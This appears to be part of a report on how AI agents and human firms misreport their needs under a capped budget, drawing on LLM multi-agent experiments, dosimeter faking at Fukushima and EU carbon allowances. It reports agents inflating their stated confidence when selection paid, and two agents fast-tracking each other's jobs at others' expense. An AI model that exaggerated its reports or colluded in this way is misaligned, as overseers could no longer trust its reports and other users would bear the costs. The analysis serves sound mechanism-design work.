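The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from agents that report confidence in their own work. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents produce candidate answers, from which a coordinator would select two. They then kept the answers and evidence fixed and changed only the rewards described to the agents. When selection brought a benefit, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could have been selected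 by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still crossed the line. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of selection comes all at once. If selection is worth b and an exaggeration of d costs η·d², where η sets the size of the penalty, exaggerating pays whenever

b > η · d².

With b = 0.04 and η = 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration smaller than 0.2 that gets it selected.

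Zhou and colleagues therefore cancel the benefit of selection with an equal deduction. Their full method also audits a random sample of answers and adds a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charge for each agent's effect on the others. In a separate test, a tool showed the agents the expected payoff of each report they could make. The average misstatement was 0.325 with the accuracy penalty alone and 0.014 with the full method. A simpler version without that charge did slightly better on this measure, at 0.007.

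These payoffs were only numbers in the agents' instructions, so the results show that agents can follow stated incentives, not that they would respond to a payment by their principals. Confidence is also easier to audit than need, because an auditor can check whether an answer was right but may never learn whether a task required 10 units of harm budget or only 6.

Agents don't always exploit a rule that rewards lying. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents rank their preferences in simulated markets, such as assigning pupils to schools. The agents told the truth much more often than people do in comparable experiments. But a strategy-proof rule didn't always produce more honesty than one that agents could manipulate, so they may have been honest out of habit, without working out what the rule rewarded. Zhou and colleagues' agents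 had their payoffs spelled out, which would explain why they behaved differently. An allocator shouldn't count on agents staying honest after training that rewards a larger allocation.

In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), agents competed for cheap computing hours and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Two agents sometimes fast-tracked each other's jobs and delayed everyone else's, without agreeing to do so. Across their simulations of competing agents, Huang and colleagues found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed when agents could still gain from exploitation and nothing in the environment prevented it.

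### Lead plates at Fukushima

Under Japanese rules, a nuclear worker who receives 50 mSv within a year must stop work and leave the area. Workers carry a dosimeter, which measures their dose and sounds an alarm when radiation is high. On 1 December 2011, nine people employed by the construction company Build-Up worked for about three hours at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant with lead plates over their dosimeters. According to *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant*, a senior company official had planned this and had the workers make the covers.

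AFP's *Japan firm 'told workers to lie about radiation dose'* (2012) reported that the apparent motive was to keep the company's contract. Each worker's remaining dose allowance was worth money to Build-Up, because a worker who reached the limit could no longer do the job. A company can legally keep workers under the limit by spreading the work among more people, but Build-Up kept the same people and lowered the readings. Some workers refused, and the official warned them that they would lose their jobs and any chance of work at other nuclear plants, according to a newspaper report quoted in Beyond Nuclear's *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings*.

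The plant's operator, TEPCO, later tested the covers and found that they lowered dosimeter readings by about 30%, according to SEJ's *Japan Nuclear* (2012). A worker who always used one would have received about 71 mSv by the time the dosimeter showed 50 mSv. How often workers used the covers is unknown. Build-Up's president said that the official admitted to a single occasion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan investigating if Fukushima workers hid radiation exposure* (2012), and labour officials began looking for other cases. Dose records can't show how often it happened, because a reading from a covered dosimeter looks the same as an ordinary low reading.

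TEPCO had given the work to a company in its own group, which subcontracted it to Build-Up. The labour ministry responded by asking both to watch their subcontractors more closely, and the government prepared to order eight companies to end an illegal staffing arrangement, as Tada (2012) reported. These measures made cheating riskier but didn't remove the motive, since a company still lost the use of any worker who reached the limit. Letting AI agents report their own charges creates the same weakness, so Mohammadi's ledger doesn't rely on their reports.

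### Carbon allowances in Europe

The problem in the European Union's carbon market was how allowances were allocated, not how emissions were measured. From 2005, the market capped carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Each government proposed how many allowances its own companies would receive, nearly all of them free, and the European Commission had to approve the plan. Few governments had verified records of past emissions, so they relied heavily on data and forecasts from the companies. The companies had a strong incentive to give high figures, and no government wanted to be stricter with its industry than its neighbours were.

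In spring 2006, independently checked figures showed that emissions in 2005 had been lower than the number of allowances. The price of an allowance fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007. The economists Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner calculated in 2008 that emissions in the first two years had been about 3% below the allowances. They stressed that a surplus doesn't prove exaggeration, because companies that cut their emissions also have allowances left over.

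The companies as a group never exceeded this ceiling, because it was too high to restrain them. Under a fixed ceiling, inflated claims only change who gets the budget. If the allocator instead sets the ceiling by adding up the claims, inflated claims also raise the total harm. Whoever sets a harm budget should therefore fix the total before asking agents or principals what they need.

The Commission used the verified figures to cut the governments' proposals for 2008 to 2012 by about a tenth. In 2013, the EU introduced a single cap and began to auction most allowances for power stations. Factories still received many free allowances, based on their past output and on the emissions of the cleanest plants in their industry. A plant whose output fell below half its past level lost half of its free allowances for the next year. A plant entitled to a million allowances would get 500,000 after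 running at 49% of its past level, but the full million after running at 51%.

In 2015, Frédéric Branger and colleagues estimated that cement makers had raised output at underused plants to stay above this threshold, which added about 5% to European production of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, in 2012. This is a real example of the ratchet, and the extra output caused extra emissions. Since 2021, free allowances have followed output more closely, adjusting when it changes by more than 15%. That makes the threshold much less important, but a plant can still earn more allowances by producing more.

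### From people to trained agents

The carbon market is a better guide to the principals behind AI agents than to the agents themselves. A company that supplies the figures for its agent's allocation has the same motive as a cement maker, even if the agent is honest. The company can also choose which agent to deploy and what to tell the agent.

The human cases are weaker evidence about the agents' own behaviour. Build-Up wanted to keep a contract and its workers feared for their jobs, but an agent has neither a contract nor a wage. Training that rewards finished tasks could give it a similar motive, but most of the experiments with language models didn't let an agent's conduct affect its later share. The experiments also concern resources that agents are supposed to use. A model trained to avoid harm might leave part of a harm budget unused, even if it would use every token of a compute budget.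 But an agent that exhausts a compute budget disrupts its own work, while the harm it causes falls mainly on other people.

People under a cap also differ from each other more than copies of one model do. At Fukushima, some workers refused to cover their dosimeters, and workers' accounts helped a newspaper expose the scheme. Nine copies of the same model, given the same instruction, might all refuse or all comply. If they all complied, none would be likely to report it, so the allocator would need a measurement that doesn't depend on any of them.
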